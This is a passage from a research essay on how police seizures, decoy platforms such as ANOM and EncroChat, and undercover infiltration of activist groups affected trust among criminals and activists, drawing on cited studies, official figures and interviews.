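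Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the December seizures, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks (Vu and Kristoff, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). The May seizures made almost no difference. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, adds that business stayed steady for the two biggest booters through both rounds of seizures.

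The fake sites probably had little to do with the December fall in attacks, because Britain's National Crime Agency revealed its own decoys only in March 2023, when attacks had already recovered. The news probably did not frighten customers much either. The May seizures did not reduce attacks more than the December ones had, even though users now had a reason to suspect the replacement sites.

The best evidence of distrust comes from the seized booters that reopened. More than half of those closed in December returned at a new address, typically within 20 hours, as did all of those closed in May, typically within 40. Although many looked almost identical to the originals, the returned sites had 80–90% fewer visits than before, and by the end of September 2023 hardly anyone used them. Some customers may have suspected that the police were running the copies, but many had probably just lost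 the address, and a search engine would have sent them to a competitor. Attacks recovered while these sites had few visitors, so the customers, or others like them, must have been buying elsewhere.

Customers could reasonably ignore the decoys. The Cambridge researchers had figures from more than 200 booters. If ten of 200 were fake, a customer choosing at random would land on one 5% of the time, and the usual penalty was a page of warnings. Hansa's users had risked far more. Some booter operators reacted more strongly than the customers. A few wrote that they were afraid of being caught, and others gave up and offered their code for sale.

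### The LockBit takeover

In February 2024, police led by the National Crime Agency took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit's core members wrote software that locks a victim's files, and partners called affiliates used it to extort money, paying the core group a share. The group also published data stolen from victims who would not pay on its website. The police kept that site running in the same design and filled it with information about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in to their control panel saw a message that the police had their details.

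The police were trying to destroy both affiliates' and victims' trust in LockBit. Affiliates learned that the core group had kept records on them and failed to protect those records. Victims learned that LockBit still had data that people had paid it to delete, which gave future victims less reason to pay.

LockBit was back online within a week, but its business did not recover as quickly as Hansa's customers had. In May 2024 the agency named the man it believed to be the leader and said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The agency was judging its own operation, and lost trust was not the only cause of the drop, because the police had also seized servers and decryption keys. Affiliates could also take their skills to a rival group, much as drug vendors change markets. LockBit survived and released a new version of its software in 2025.

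The effect may have lasted longer among affiliates because they rely on the core group for longer than customers rely on a booter. Affiliates share their victims and income with the group over months, and they have other groups to choose from. A customer who wants one cheap attack risks little by trying another site.

### Markets and messaging apps since 2020

Around 2020, Trend Micro, which sells security services, found that people on criminal markets still worried that police were watching them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that they worried just as openly about exit scams, and that someone had set up a site called DarkNet Trust to verify vendors. Tony Lee of Trend Micro, quoted in South China Morning Post's *No honor among thieves*, called the erosion of trust one of the biggest changes since 2015. Neither article shows how much of the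 distrust was due to police and how much to scams.

Users often can't tell whether a market closed because of a police operation or an exit scam. Monopoly Market went offline at the end of 2021 with no explanation, and many took it for another exit scam. In May 2023, Europol announced that German police had seized the site and that the evidence had helped to arrest 288 people. Former customers had been at risk of arrest for almost a year and a half without knowing it. Users who remember this have reason to be nervous whenever a market disappears without explanation.

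The same uncertainty returned in June 2025, when police in several European countries closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 customers. The site went offline some days before the official announcement, so users had to guess why. Eight years after Hansa, many still moved to the largest remaining Western market, Abacus, as ElBahrawy and colleagues would have predicted. Abacus vanished in early July, probably in an exit scam, in which the operators steal users' money.

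Some trade has left the markets for ordinary messaging apps. Soon after AlphaBay and Hansa closed, the security firm Flashpoint saw sellers begin to offer similar goods on Telegram and on Discord, a chat service for gamers. Flashpoint doubted that Discord could replace AlphaBay because it had neither vendor ratings nor escrow. Regular customers can trade without these protections. In Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals*, Eileen Ormsby, who writes about the darknet, said buyers were moving to direct deals because they trusted their long-standing vendors more than the new markets.

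Ormsby's explanation works for old customers but not for the many strangers who now trade on Telegram. Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues call Telegram a central hub for cybercrime, even though its users lack stable identities and a reputation within a community. If fear of covert agents had been the main reason for leaving the markets, Telegram would be an odd place to go, since a police officer can open an account as easily as anyone else. Convenience probably explains more of the move. Telegram needs no special browser, and a seller whose channel disappears can open another in minutes.

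Sellers had moved to Telegram from markets whose administrators might secretly be police, but the company that owned Telegram could also cooperate with the police. French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and the following month the company said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of criminal suspects in response to valid legal requests.

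## How did criminals communicate after EncroChat and ANOM were exposed?

Telegram is free, but wholesale drug dealers paid thousands of euros a year for phones that could do little except send encrypted messages to other customers of the same company. Between 2018 and 2024, police closed at least six such phone and messaging services, usually after reading their messages for weeks or months. Each time, customers who had not been arrested had to choose a replacement.

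### How the two deceptions worked

EncroChat was a real business that charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for six months' service, with a helpdesk open day and night, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Messages could delete themselves, and a special PIN wiped the phone. French police began investigating in 2017 because they kept finding the phones in operations against criminal groups. They discovered that the company used servers in France, and in spring 2020 they and the Dutch police got into the system.

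EncroChat used end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the server between them never handles readable text. The readable text still exists on both phones. The French police have kept their exact method secret, but England's Court of Appeal accepted that they had copied the messages from storage, not in transit, as VICE's *The EncroChat Hack Was Hailed as a Major Coup Against Gangsters* reported in 2022. Albrecht, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack*, point out that one company sold the modified Android phones, ran the message service and managed the encryption keys, so customers had no independent party who might have noticed a problem.

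EncroChat noticed the police operation on 13 June 2020 and told its users to throw their phones away. Most did, according to Whale Hunting, a newsletter about financial crime, but the police already had months of messages. The police announced the operation on 2 July.

The people behind ANOM deceived its users from the start. In March 2018 the FBI closed Phantom Secure, a Canadian company whose phones it believed only criminals used. A person who had sold phones for both Phantom Secure and its rival Sky Global was developing a new one, and offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant* (Cheviron, 2021), written by an FBI agent on the case, gives the fullest account of what followed. The FBI, the Australian Federal Police and the informant built a master key into the system that attached itself to every message. Each message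 sent outside the United States was also copied to a server where police could unlock it, like a blind carbon copy of an email.

In October 2018 the informant offered the phones to three former Phantom Secure sellers with contacts in Australian organised crime, who expected to make a lot of money and handed out about 50. ANOM phones were not sold in shops or online, so a buyer had to know a seller who would vouch for him. Phone companies had adopted this rule to keep the police out, but it screened only the customers. The buyers trusted the sellers and the sellers trusted the informant, the only one of them who knew that the FBI was behind the company.

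The table gives official figures for EncroChat, ANOM and Sky ECC, the Sky Global network that came between the other two. The EncroChat figures are from Eurojust. The Sky ECC figures are from *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025), an EU-funded study. The ANOM figures are from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* and the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside*.

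| | EncroChat | Sky ECC | ANOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A private company | A private company | The FBI, through an informant |
| How police read it | French and Dutch police broke in, spring 2020 | Belgian, Dutch and French police broke in, February 2021 | Master key built in from the start, 2018 |
| Size | 60,000 users | 170,000 users | More than 12,000 phones sold |
| Messages collected | 115 million | More than 1 billion, from 70,000 phones | 27 million |
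| How users found out | Warning from the company, June 2020 | Police raids, March 2021 | FBI announcement, June 2021 |
| Arrests worldwide | 6,558 by June 2023 | About 80 on the first day in Belgium and the Netherlands | 993 by the end of August 2021 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. For example, Eurojust calls the 115 million "conversations" in one paragraph and "messages" in another, and many of the people arrested may not have had a phone themselves.

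Police made enough arrests to distort any later comparison. The National Crime Agency counted about 10,000 EncroChat users in Britain, and British police had arrested 2,864 people as a result of the operation by June 2022. If most of them had EncroChat phones, more than a quarter of the British customers were in custody or on bail when they might otherwise have been choosing a new service. In Australia, where 1,659 ANOM phones had been active, police had charged 392 people by June 2024 (Australian Federal Police, *Operation Ironside third anniversary*, 2024).

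### From one phone to the next

After Phantom Secure closed, thousands of drug traffickers looked for another provider. The reporter Joseph Cox said on the 404 Media podcast that he thought some of them had probably gone to Sky ECC. Two years later, many EncroChat users also moved to Sky ECC because they believed its network was more secure, according to Collins and colleagues. By 2021 Sky ECC was thought to be the largest network of its kind in the world. Belgian, Dutch and French police were reading its messages by mid-February that year, about eight months after EncroChat's warning.

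ANOM also gained customers from EncroChat's closure, though nobody has published how many. It grew from several hundred users in October 2019 to about 3,000 active users in March 2021. Even if all 3,000 had come from EncroChat, they would have been only 5% of its users.

The effect of Sky ECC's closure is much clearer. On 9 March 2021 police made hundreds of raids using Sky messages, and on 12 March American prosecutors announced charges against Sky Global's chief executive. By 17 May, ANOM, which the police secretly owned, had close to 9,000 active users. It had gained twice as many in the nine weeks or so since the charges as in the previous two and a half years. Cheviron attributes the increase directly to the Sky charges, and the timing supports this, since ANOM would have gained only a few hundred users at its earlier pace. So about two thirds of the people using ANOM shortly before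 its exposure had left Sky after learning that police had broken into it.

Most Sky users did not move to ANOM. ANOM's 6,000 newcomers equal about 4% of Sky's 170,000 users, or 9% of the 70,000 phones whose messages police intercepted. The other Sky users were in custody, had stopped using special phones, or had gone somewhere that nobody counted. The ANOM figures show that exposing one service can drive some of its users to another that police secretly run.

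The Guardian's *Cracking the apps* reports that Sky Global's lawyers claim the authorities closed the company partly to help ANOM. The charges against Sky and the ANOM operation both came from San Diego, and Dutch police and the FBI had used the same method in 2017, when the closure of AlphaBay sent its users to Hansa. But the European raids happened three days before the charges, and by then any careful customer would already have been leaving Sky. The FBI certainly gained from the closure, but whether it planned to is unproven.

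People bought another phone so soon partly because the sellers had not changed. ANOM's informant had previously sold Phantom Secure and Sky phones, and the first people to distribute ANOM had sold Phantom Secure. A customer whose phone had failed could go back to the same seller, who now recommended a different brand. Similarly, after Hansa, Reddit users lost confidence in markets but still meant to buy from vendors they knew.

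In March 2021, the month ANOM began to grow fastest, a blogger called canyouguess67 publicly warned that it was a "scam". He had tested one of the phones and found it sending data to insecure servers in Australia and the United States, according to SpaceDaily. He worried about how many of the internet addresses belonged to companies in the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with one another. The post was later deleted. The blogger was nearly right, but customers had reason to discount his warning. Andrew Young, a former prosecutor on the case, said that phone companies in this business routinely hack and discredit their competitors (American University's *The FBI's Operation Trojan Shield*). Customers could therefore expect to see accusations against ANOM whether or not it was genuine.

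Some groups tried to protect themselves by using more than one service. Cheviron describes criminals who arranged drug shipments on ANOM and hid the proceeds using Sky or a third service, Ciphr. This was a sensible precaution because police who broke into one service would see only half of the business, and it didn't require the criminals to trust any particular company. But in February and March 2021, police were reading both ANOM and Sky.

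### Why the FBI told everyone

The FBI wanted its ANOM operation to be publicized, whereas the police who read EncroChat had nothing to gain from being discovered. Cheviron wrote that one aim of the FBI's operation was to shake confidence in the whole industry by showing that the FBI was willing and able to enter it. "We aim to shatter any confidence in the hardened encrypted device industry", said Randy Grossman, the acting US attorney in San Diego, on the day of the announcement. The FBI calls a device "hardened" if it encrypts its communications, its stored data or both.

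There were also practical reasons to end the ANOM operation. The foreign court order that let the FBI receive the messages expired on 7 June 2021, the day before the announcement. *The FBI's Operation Trojan Shield*, a graduate student's paper for American University, suggests that partner police forces may also have wanted a quick success, or that the informant was in danger.

ANOM should have damaged trust more than EncroChat did. After EncroChat, users could decide that the company had been careless and look for a better one, but after ANOM they had to consider that any company, however good its encryption, might belong to the police, and that a friend who recommended it might have been fooled. Experts made similar predictions within days. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organised crime at the Brookings Institution, told Agence France-Presse that leading criminals would "become very distrustful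 of each other" (Lauras, 2021, *Risky undercover work key in ANOM police coup*). Bryce Pardo of the RAND Corporation guessed that many users were smashing their phones and going into hiding, and thought that other groups might be frightened away from encrypted chat altogether. *Targeting Enablers of Transnational Crime*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that the operation would remove "any traces of criminal complacency" about encrypted communications.

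### Smaller services and ordinary apps

Some criminals remained complacent about encrypted messaging services. In September 2024 police in several countries took down one called Ghost and arrested 51 people, after investigators noticed people using it in Sweden, France, Spain and the Netherlands (Eurojust's *51 arrests in wide-scale operation to take down encrypted communication platform* (2024)). In December police closed another, Matrix (unrelated to the legitimate messaging project at matrix.org), after French and Dutch investigators had read its messages for three months.

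Users could join Matrix only by invitation, as with ANOM. *Takedown of MATRIX* (Riehle, 2024) reports that the service had more than 40 servers and also went by Mactrix, Totalsec, X-quantum and Q-safe. The extra names may have made Matrix harder to find. They also made it riskier to split work between brands, because a gang that used Totalsec for shipments and Q-safe for money could have put everything on the same network without knowing it.

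Investigators collected 2.3 million messages in 33 languages from the encrypted service Matrix, a fiftieth of what they collected from EncroChat. Both collections took a few months, but the EncroChat total included older messages stored before the police got in. Help Net Security's *Police takes down Matrix encrypted chat service used by criminals* (2024) quotes a Europol statement that the encrypted communication landscape had become more fragmented and that criminals were turning to "less-established or custom-built" tools. The Australian Federal Police also say that criminals have diversified their communications since the ANOM operation began in 2018.

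The sequence of closures fits this description, but neither agency says how many criminals use each kind of service. Police know very little about the services they have not broken into, so their statements would leave out a large network that they had never penetrated. The largest known service of 2024 may therefore have been much smaller than the largest one that existed.

The evidence on ordinary apps is weaker still, because all of it is opinion, mostly from people who meet mainly the criminals who get caught. In 2022, crime experts told VICE that most senior British drug criminals were combining Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal with in-person meetings. Julian Richards, a solicitor who defends people in such cases, said some would use only services with servers in places they thought the police could not easily reach, such as Dubai. *The FBI's Operation Trojan Shield* says no major shift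 in criminal behaviour had emerged.

Finding a dealer on WhatsApp also doesn't show that he moved there because of EncroChat or ANOM. *Going dark* (2021), a study of Dutch court cases involving encrypted phones, notes that an offender might use WhatsApp with customers or victims and a special phone with accomplices. Many dealers had probably been using both for years. Researchers could detect a move by surveying dealers about which app they used for which purpose before and after June 2021, but the experts' accounts aren't enough to detect one.

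There is no count of in-person meetings either. The Australian Federal Police say that after their operation, criminals had to take greater risks to communicate. This is plausible, since people who meet can be followed and overheard, but the police ran the operation themselves and give no figures to support the claim.

### Did the drug trade slow down?

Drug prices, purity and consumption are among the few things researchers measure regularly, and the EncroChat arrests have barely affected them. In the Netherlands, the average purity of cocaine rose from 65% in 2018 to 71% in 2021, while a gram still cost about €50. If the arrests had cut supply, dealers should have raised prices or diluted the drug.

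Britain may have had a brief wholesale shortage of drugs. One police officer interviewed during the pandemic for *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK* estimated that cocaine and heroin prices had risen by up to £10,000 a kilo in some regions. Street prices had not noticeably changed. A supplier in Bradford told the criminologist Mo Qasim that business slowed after the first EncroChat arrests because prices per kilo "went stupid", but that it soon recovered. The pandemic had closed some smuggling routes in the same months, so the brief rise may have had little to do with EncroChat.

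Collins and colleagues looked for longer-term effects of the closure of Sky ECC. The Belgian authorities had obtained 1,093 convictions from its messages by March 2024, and cocaine seizures by Belgian customs fell from 121 tonnes in 2023 to 44 tonnes in 2024. In the 2023 sewage samples, cocaine residues in Brussels and Antwerp also fell more than almost anywhere else in Europe. But seizures kept breaking records for two years after Sky closed, which is a long delay if fear among traffickers caused the later fall. The ports had tightened security in the meantime, and Spain, Sweden and Britain were reporting record seizures, so smugglers had probably changed routes. The price of a kilo of cocaine in Belgium fell from €25,000–35,000 in 2021 to €24,000–26,000 in 2024, and cocaine use had risen in 49 of the 72 European cities with sewage samples. Collins and colleagues conclude that the broader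 drug market was largely unaffected.

In Australia, police seized 6.6 tonnes of drugs through ANOM, about 16% of all illicit drugs seized there in a year. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Law enforcement's impact on the meth market* reports that methylamphetamine use fell one to three months after large seizures, usually for two to four months. That work is not about ANOM, but it means that a dip in drug use in late 2021 would not have been evidence of distrust, because the seizures alone could explain it.

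People in several countries have to agree on prices, dates and hiding places to import a container of cocaine. Because the imports continued, those people must have found some way to communicate. The supply figures don't show whether they did so through Signal, on another encrypted phone or in person, or how nervous they were.

Nobody has measured violence well enough to tell whether exposing the services increased it. British police say they averted more than 200 threats to life while reading EncroChat, and the FBI says it mitigated more than 150 through ANOM. Both counts depend on how seriously police took each threat, and they cover only the period when police could read the messages. Police lost that source of warnings when each service closed. If leading criminals came to distrust each other, as Felbab-Brown predicted, some of them may have resorted to violence. Rival gangs could also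 have fought over the territory of those arrested. Collins and colleagues found that enforcement often made violence worse in countries with weak institutions, but those cases did not involve encrypted phones.

### Broken trust or a bad product?

Until the spring of 2021, many users seem to have blamed the particular service. They left EncroChat for Sky, and some left Sky for ANOM, although each closure showed that police could defeat a company that had promised complete secrecy. By the time ANOM was growing, police had already got into two earlier services, Ennetcom and IronChat. A heroin and cocaine wholesaler from Bradford told Qasim that he and other EncroChat users "got over-confident". People wrote openly about drugs and prices, with "no code words, nothing".

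After ANOM, the services that police are known to have broken into were smaller, which suggests that fewer people were willing to rely on such companies, but there are other explanations. The most active customers of the big networks were the most likely to be in prison. Selling the phones had also become dangerous, which may have reduced the supply even if buyers still wanted them. The head of Phantom Secure had been sentenced to nine years, and the American indictment over ANOM charged 17 of its distributors. Owning one of the phones could also attract police attention, whoever ran the company. French police had begun investigating EncroChat for that reason. A dealer might therefore have moved to WhatsApp to blend in with its many ordinary users, even if he still trusted the phone companies.

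Some criminals distrusted EncroChat before it was exposed. Tyrone, a London cocaine supplier who has avoided serious convictions, told VICE that "most of the smart people didn't get on EncroChat at all", because police were bound to try to break into it. He said this after the exposure, and the claim flatters him. But people who never joined could not be caught through EncroChat or counted among those who left it, so studies of former users will tend to overstate how trusting criminals were.

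None of the evidence shows the breakdown of trust between criminal partners that Felbab-Brown expected. If traffickers did go back to meeting face to face, that would suggest trust survived, since a trafficker who gives up his phone and travels to see someone must still trust that person. The wholesalers who replaced the arrested ones also had to find suppliers and customers who would deal with them. Qasim's second informant said more people were selling drugs in Bradford after EncroChat was exposed than before.

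The police had mixed interests in how far criminals' distrust should go. If the ANOM announcement had ended confidence in special phones, nobody would have joined Ghost or Matrix, and investigators would have lost the messages they read there. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* (2024) announced the end of Matrix and added that this would "not be the last time" that authorities read criminals' messages as they were sent. The warning could deter only criminals who believed it, but authorities could read such messages again only if enough criminals ignored it.

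## What happened in activist groups that discovered undercover police?

Activists had protested and gone on holiday with the officers who were reporting on them, and sometimes lived with them, whereas EncroChat users never met the officers who read their messages. Activists' experience is more useful than the drug markets for understanding trust between people who know each other, but it is harder to measure. Nobody has tracked activists as van Wegberg and Verburgh tracked vendors, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, often with very few people.

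### Mark Kennedy and the public inquiry

In 2003 a police officer named Mark Kennedy joined British environmental groups as "Mark Stone". He stayed for seven years, paid for vans and equipment, and had a relationship with the campaigner Kate Wilson, which his managers knew about. Activists confronted him in 2010, and someone anonymously posted his identity on Indymedia, a site where activists published their own news. Newspapers began covering the story in January 2011.

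Activists and journalists then identified other officers, some of whom had disappeared years before. Stephens Griffin's *‘Everyone was questioning everything’* reports that more than 150 undercover officers infiltrated more than 1,000 political groups, most of them left-wing, between 1968 and 2011. Kennedy worked for the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, which police chiefs set up in 1999. Others had served in the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that operated from 1968 to 2008. One of them, Bob Lambert, had a child with an activist, and the force later paid her £425,000.

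In 2013 Peter Francis, a former undercover officer, said his superiors had told him to spy on the family of the murdered teenager Stephen Lawrence and try to smear them. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015. It began hearing evidence in 2020 and finished its open hearings on the Special Demonstration Squad in September 2026. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* puts the cost at £145 million.

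The inquiry may not finish its work. The Home Office launched a consultation on the inquiry's future in the summer of 2026. Many of the people police had spied on boycotted the questionnaire, which they called "rigged", and published their own report in November. They believe ministers want to shut the inquiry down, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). Prosecutors have begun reviewing evidence about officers who deceived women into relationships, as IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026) reported in August.

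Exposure is also incomplete. An internal Metropolitan Police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers. The report acknowledged that some women might have had such a relationship "without being aware", and the police chose not to tell them. The inquiry has since identified seven more officers, and a group that represents the women says there were at least 60 women. One relationship came to light only because a member of the public saw the campaigner Helen Steel give evidence in 2024. The officer had denied having any sexual relationships, first to police investigators and then to the inquiry.

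Police also destroyed files on anti-war campaigners, unions and several individuals before the inquiry began, according to Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*. Sixteen years after Kennedy's exposure, British activists still cannot work out how common undercover officers were in their groups. Someone whose friend moved abroad in the 1990s and stopped writing may never find out whether that friend was an officer.

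### Why the police were there

Anderson's *Infiltrated, Intimidated and Undermined* quotes a 2012 police inspectorate report that gave the Special Demonstration Squad's purpose as "preventing serious crimes associated with protest". Kennedy's unit had the wider task of gathering general intelligence to prevent disorder and help local forces police protests. Collecting evidence for trials was not its main purpose.

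Canadian police gave a similar reason for infiltrating groups before the G8 and G20 summits of 2010. Their joint security unit wrote that the problem was activists advocating crime, not their ideologies in themselves. The statement appears in *Political Policing and the Surveillance Matrix*, an article that Matt Cicero wrote with a co-author for other activists. Cicero is not a neutral source, because police had charged him over the firebombing of an Ottawa bank. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

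Some activists did commit serious crimes. One man received four years in prison for the Ottawa fire and damage to a second branch, and British courts jailed 13 animal rights campaigners for conspiracy to blackmail. But police also took an interest in groups that planned no such crimes, and the Canadian list of "domestic groups of concern" included Oxfam and Greenpeace.

Kennedy may even have encouraged a crime. In April 2009 police arrested 114 people over a plan to shut down the coal-fired power station at Ratcliffe-on-Soar. One of them, whom Stephens Griffin calls Ashley, said the group had decided to go ahead because Kennedy drove to the site and reported that the police had left. Prosecutors did not disclose recordings of the planning meetings. When this emerged, one trial collapsed, and appeal judges quashed the convictions from another. The judges said Kennedy had arguably been an agent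 provocateur, someone who secretly works for the authorities and incites others to break the law.

The police's reasons for infiltrating a group affected what it could do after discovering the undercover officers. Members who had planned something illegal could hope that the police would leave them alone if they stopped, but a group that had only organised lawful protests had no illegal plans to drop.

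### Doubt about old friends

Stephens Griffin interviewed eight environmental activists about their lives, usually for around two hours each. Two had been close to undercover officers and the others had known them less well. None was a woman whom an officer had deceived into a relationship. The activists agreed to talk only after people they trusted had vouched for him. He says his findings cannot be generalised from so small a group and suggests a large survey, which nobody seems to have done.

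Several of the eight said they had lost confidence in their memories. Eli, who had known the officers only distantly, said he, his partner and their friends went over every meeting with the officers, looking for inconsistencies. While the story was in the news, his partner bought all the papers every morning. Megan said the discovery made her "question the whole reality of it".

Madeleine could not make sense of the protests against the 2005 G8 summit in Scotland. Kennedy had hired a fleet of minibuses, apparently with his own money, to take activists to the roads they meant to block, and he was also telling the police where the buses were going. Somebody in her position has to ask which of the group's achievements were its own, and whether a protest failed because the plan was bad or because the police knew about it.

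An activist had valued the years she spent with the agent, and discovering who he was could leave her unsure what they had meant. In 2026 Helen Steel told the inquiry about a photograph from a holiday with John Dines, the officer who had deceived her into a relationship. The picture had stood for one of the happiest days of her life, but *Spycops* (Foot, 2026) quotes her as saying she now could not understand "the way he's just looking at the camera". By contrast, a drug buyer who learned that police had run Hansa might fear arrest, but he had received his parcels and knew what they contained.

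How badly people took the news seems to have depended partly on whether they had expected a spy. James had been a good friend of Kennedy's, but he came from the animal rights movement, where police had bugged meetings, and he had assumed there would be one. "It wasn't a case of if, it was a case of who?" he said. He was disappointed but did not question his past. He thought that people who had grown up in conflict with the state coped much better.

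James also had to persuade other activists that the story was true. Some wanted Indymedia to take down the anonymous post because it gave no evidence. He told them he knew who had written it and used his own reputation to back it up. The news about Kennedy therefore spread through personal vouching, which was also how Kennedy had got in.

### Members who left

Ashley said that the news "really broke apart" the local activist community, which never regained the energy of the mid-2000s. Before Kennedy's exposure, people often suggested a walk without phones, outlined a possible action and asked whether Ashley wanted to join, but afterwards these invitations stopped. Eli, by contrast, thought that most people had carried on, some by campaigning against the police, though he was sure that a few had been too shaken to continue.

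Both may be right about their own circles. Stephens Griffin uses "derailing" to describe what happened to people such as James, who gave up climate and animal rights work to help activists learn from the infiltration. James remained politically active, but a study that counted only environmental protesters would record him as frightened away.

Stephens Griffin points out that some people would have left anyway because of careers, children or exhaustion. Others had dropped out before the exposure, after arrests that Kennedy had helped to bring about. The interviews probably also miss many of the people who suffered most, because Stephens Griffin found his participants through other activists, who were more likely to know those still involved than those who had cut all ties.

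In the case of the Cardiff Anarchist Network, it would be easy to blame exposure for damage that the agent had already done. Anderson interviewed a former member, Verity Smith, about the agent, "Marco Jacobs", who started coming to meetings after the 2005 summit. Jacobs said that activists in Brighton had been hostile to him and that he had heard Cardiff was more welcoming. "We took people at face-value", Smith said. Jacobs always had money for drinks and encouraged a pub culture that left out members with jobs or children. He belittled people behind their backs and made fun of anyone who suggested direct action. Members, including Smith, began to feel unwanted and left.

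When he announced that he was moving to Cyprus, about fourteen people came to his farewell dinner. Smith and several others already suspected him, but the group was so divided that they shared their suspicions only after he stopped answering messages. People outside the group often didn't believe them until newspapers confirmed his identity after the Kennedy story. The network had been "in tatters" since before he left, so exposure cannot have destroyed it. If anything, exposure helped the remaining members, because other activists finally believed them.

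Smith was looking back after learning that he was a police officer, and that knowledge can make ordinary quarrels look like sabotage. Radical groups often shrink after a big protest even when nobody sabotages them. This is one member's account, and she says others may have different opinions.

Covert agents can also deter people from joining a group at all. In *What if she's from the FBI?*, Cunningham and Noakes (2008) describe the costs that covert agents impose on individuals as well as organisations, drawing on the FBI's covert campaigns against political groups and on research into the role of emotions in protest. Potential participants weigh the risk, and if enough of them decide against taking part, a large pool of possible supporters shrinks to a smaller, more marginal group. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper relies on historical examples and does not measure how many people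 stay away. The interviews in this section could not measure this either, because researchers find their interviewees among people who did join.

### Trust in New Zealand

*Social Control and Trust in the New Zealand Environmental Movement* (O'Brien, 2013) found much less lasting harm. The spies in its cases allegedly worked for state-owned companies, not the police. In the late 1990s, a supporter of logging attended meetings of a group occupying trees in a native forest, then left to form a rival organisation. Nobody proved that the logging company had sent him. Some years later, Save Happy Valley, a group occupying the site of a proposed coal mine, discovered that the mining company was getting information from a paid informer among the group's members.

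O'Brien distinguishes thick trust, which binds people who share an identity and know each other well, from thin trust, which lets acquaintances and separate groups work together. He expected infiltration to harm thin trust most, because people who feel threatened fall back on their closest friends. In 2010 and 2011 he interviewed 17 people, 11 of whom were current or former members of the environmental movement.

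One interviewee described the outrage over the coal mine informer as "really quite visceral". Another said that people had been cautious with new members immediately afterwards, but that most groups would not treat them differently. O'Brien concludes that the shock was brief, people came to accept spying as a downside of activism, and trust was "relatively robust".

His evidence does not quite show this, because he interviewed each person only once, a few years after the event, and the outrage and the acceptance come from different people. He also approached six members of the infiltrated groups. Those who replied were interested but refused to take part, partly because they did not want to strengthen the organisations that had tried to undermine them. The acceptance therefore comes from people who were close to the infiltrated groups but not in them. They also thought that spies targeted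 radical groups, so many of them had little reason to feel at risk. The study gives stronger evidence that exposure in one group did not spread distrust through the whole movement than that the group itself recovered.

### Security culture and newcomers

Activists call their shared rules for protecting themselves "security culture". The rules cover what people may say and to whom, how the group checks newcomers, and what to do if somebody turns out to be an agent. A typical group discusses sensitive plans in person, away from phones, and tells people only what they need to know.

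Limiting what people share works even against an agent nobody suspects, since he cannot report what he never hears, but it mainly protects people from prosecution. Two undercover officers joined activist groups in Ottawa before the 2010 summits, but the authorities convicted only one person over the attacks on the two bank branches. Cicero takes this as evidence that refusing to cooperate with the police works. But he argues that security culture cannot do much about officers who are not trying to build a criminal case. An officer can follow all its rules while learning who is friends with whom or, like "Marco Jacobs", discouraging people.

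Checking newcomers is less reliable. One of the Ottawa officers entered activist circles through an anarchist bookshop and worked with an Indigenous solidarity group for about 18 months. When activists later formed a group to protest the summits, they already knew him. Kennedy stayed for seven years, an officer in Madrid for more than six, and an informer in New Zealand for ten. A probation of a few months would not have exposed any of them.

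Recommendations from friends have the same weakness, because an infiltrator may have deceived the friends too. Carol, one of Stephens Griffin's interviewees, said that when she met someone whom others trusted, she now wondered whether he had "been fooling them for ages". Still, a long probation makes infiltration more expensive, because a police force has to pay an officer for months of washing up and handing out leaflets before he learns anything.

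*Undeterred* (Thomas-Hébert, 2026) summarises a 2008 study by Starr and colleagues, who found that some activist groups became so absorbed in security that they neglected organising. Some stopped taking notes, so they could not learn from past campaigns. People who feared infiltrators were also less willing to make long-term commitments.

Nobody has counted the hours activists lose to checking for surveillance, but there are examples. After police raided Rachel's home on information from Kennedy, somebody gave her a toy fox to raffle at a benefit concert. She and her family cut off its head and pulled out the stuffing to look for microphones, then had to buy another prize.

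Many activists dislike vetting on principle. One of O'Brien's interviewees said that asking newcomers for a CV went against the spirit of the movement. A practical objection is that a group accepting only friends of friends cannot grow when a new issue brings strangers to its meetings. That criticism also appears in the most recent evidence, two studies published in July 2026.

### Madrid and New York

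For *Repression in Disguise* (2026), Arslanalp and Betancor Nuez interviewed 17 activists and lawyers, all but one from Madrid, about police infiltration and fines for protesting. Journalists and activists had exposed several undercover officers in the city since 2020. One had spent three years in a network that supports activists in trouble with the police. Another had posed as a student for two years and allegedly sent threats to his former comrades after they discovered him in 2024.

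Groups responded by putting new members on probation and restricting sensitive information to senior ones, and decisions took longer. These restrictions were a big change for a movement that had grown out of the 2011 Indignados protests, which anybody could join. One activist said some groups now accept only people already known in other trusted circles, and called this "a mistake" because public anger was growing and the groups were turning fresh energy away.

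Some groups organised sessions in which members could talk openly about the betrayal, with help from specialists who treat victims of political violence. Separate groups began to hold joint assemblies and security training. In January 2025, people the police had spied on published a manual for spotting undercover officers.

Thomas-Hébert spent 24 months between 2016 and 2019 among New York groups that practise civil disobedience, openly breaking laws in protest and accepting arrest. The main group, given the pseudonym Collective Action Now, was founded after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Thomas-Hébert also conducted 40 interviews and read police documents and 187 oral histories from ACT UP, an AIDS campaign founded in the 1980s.

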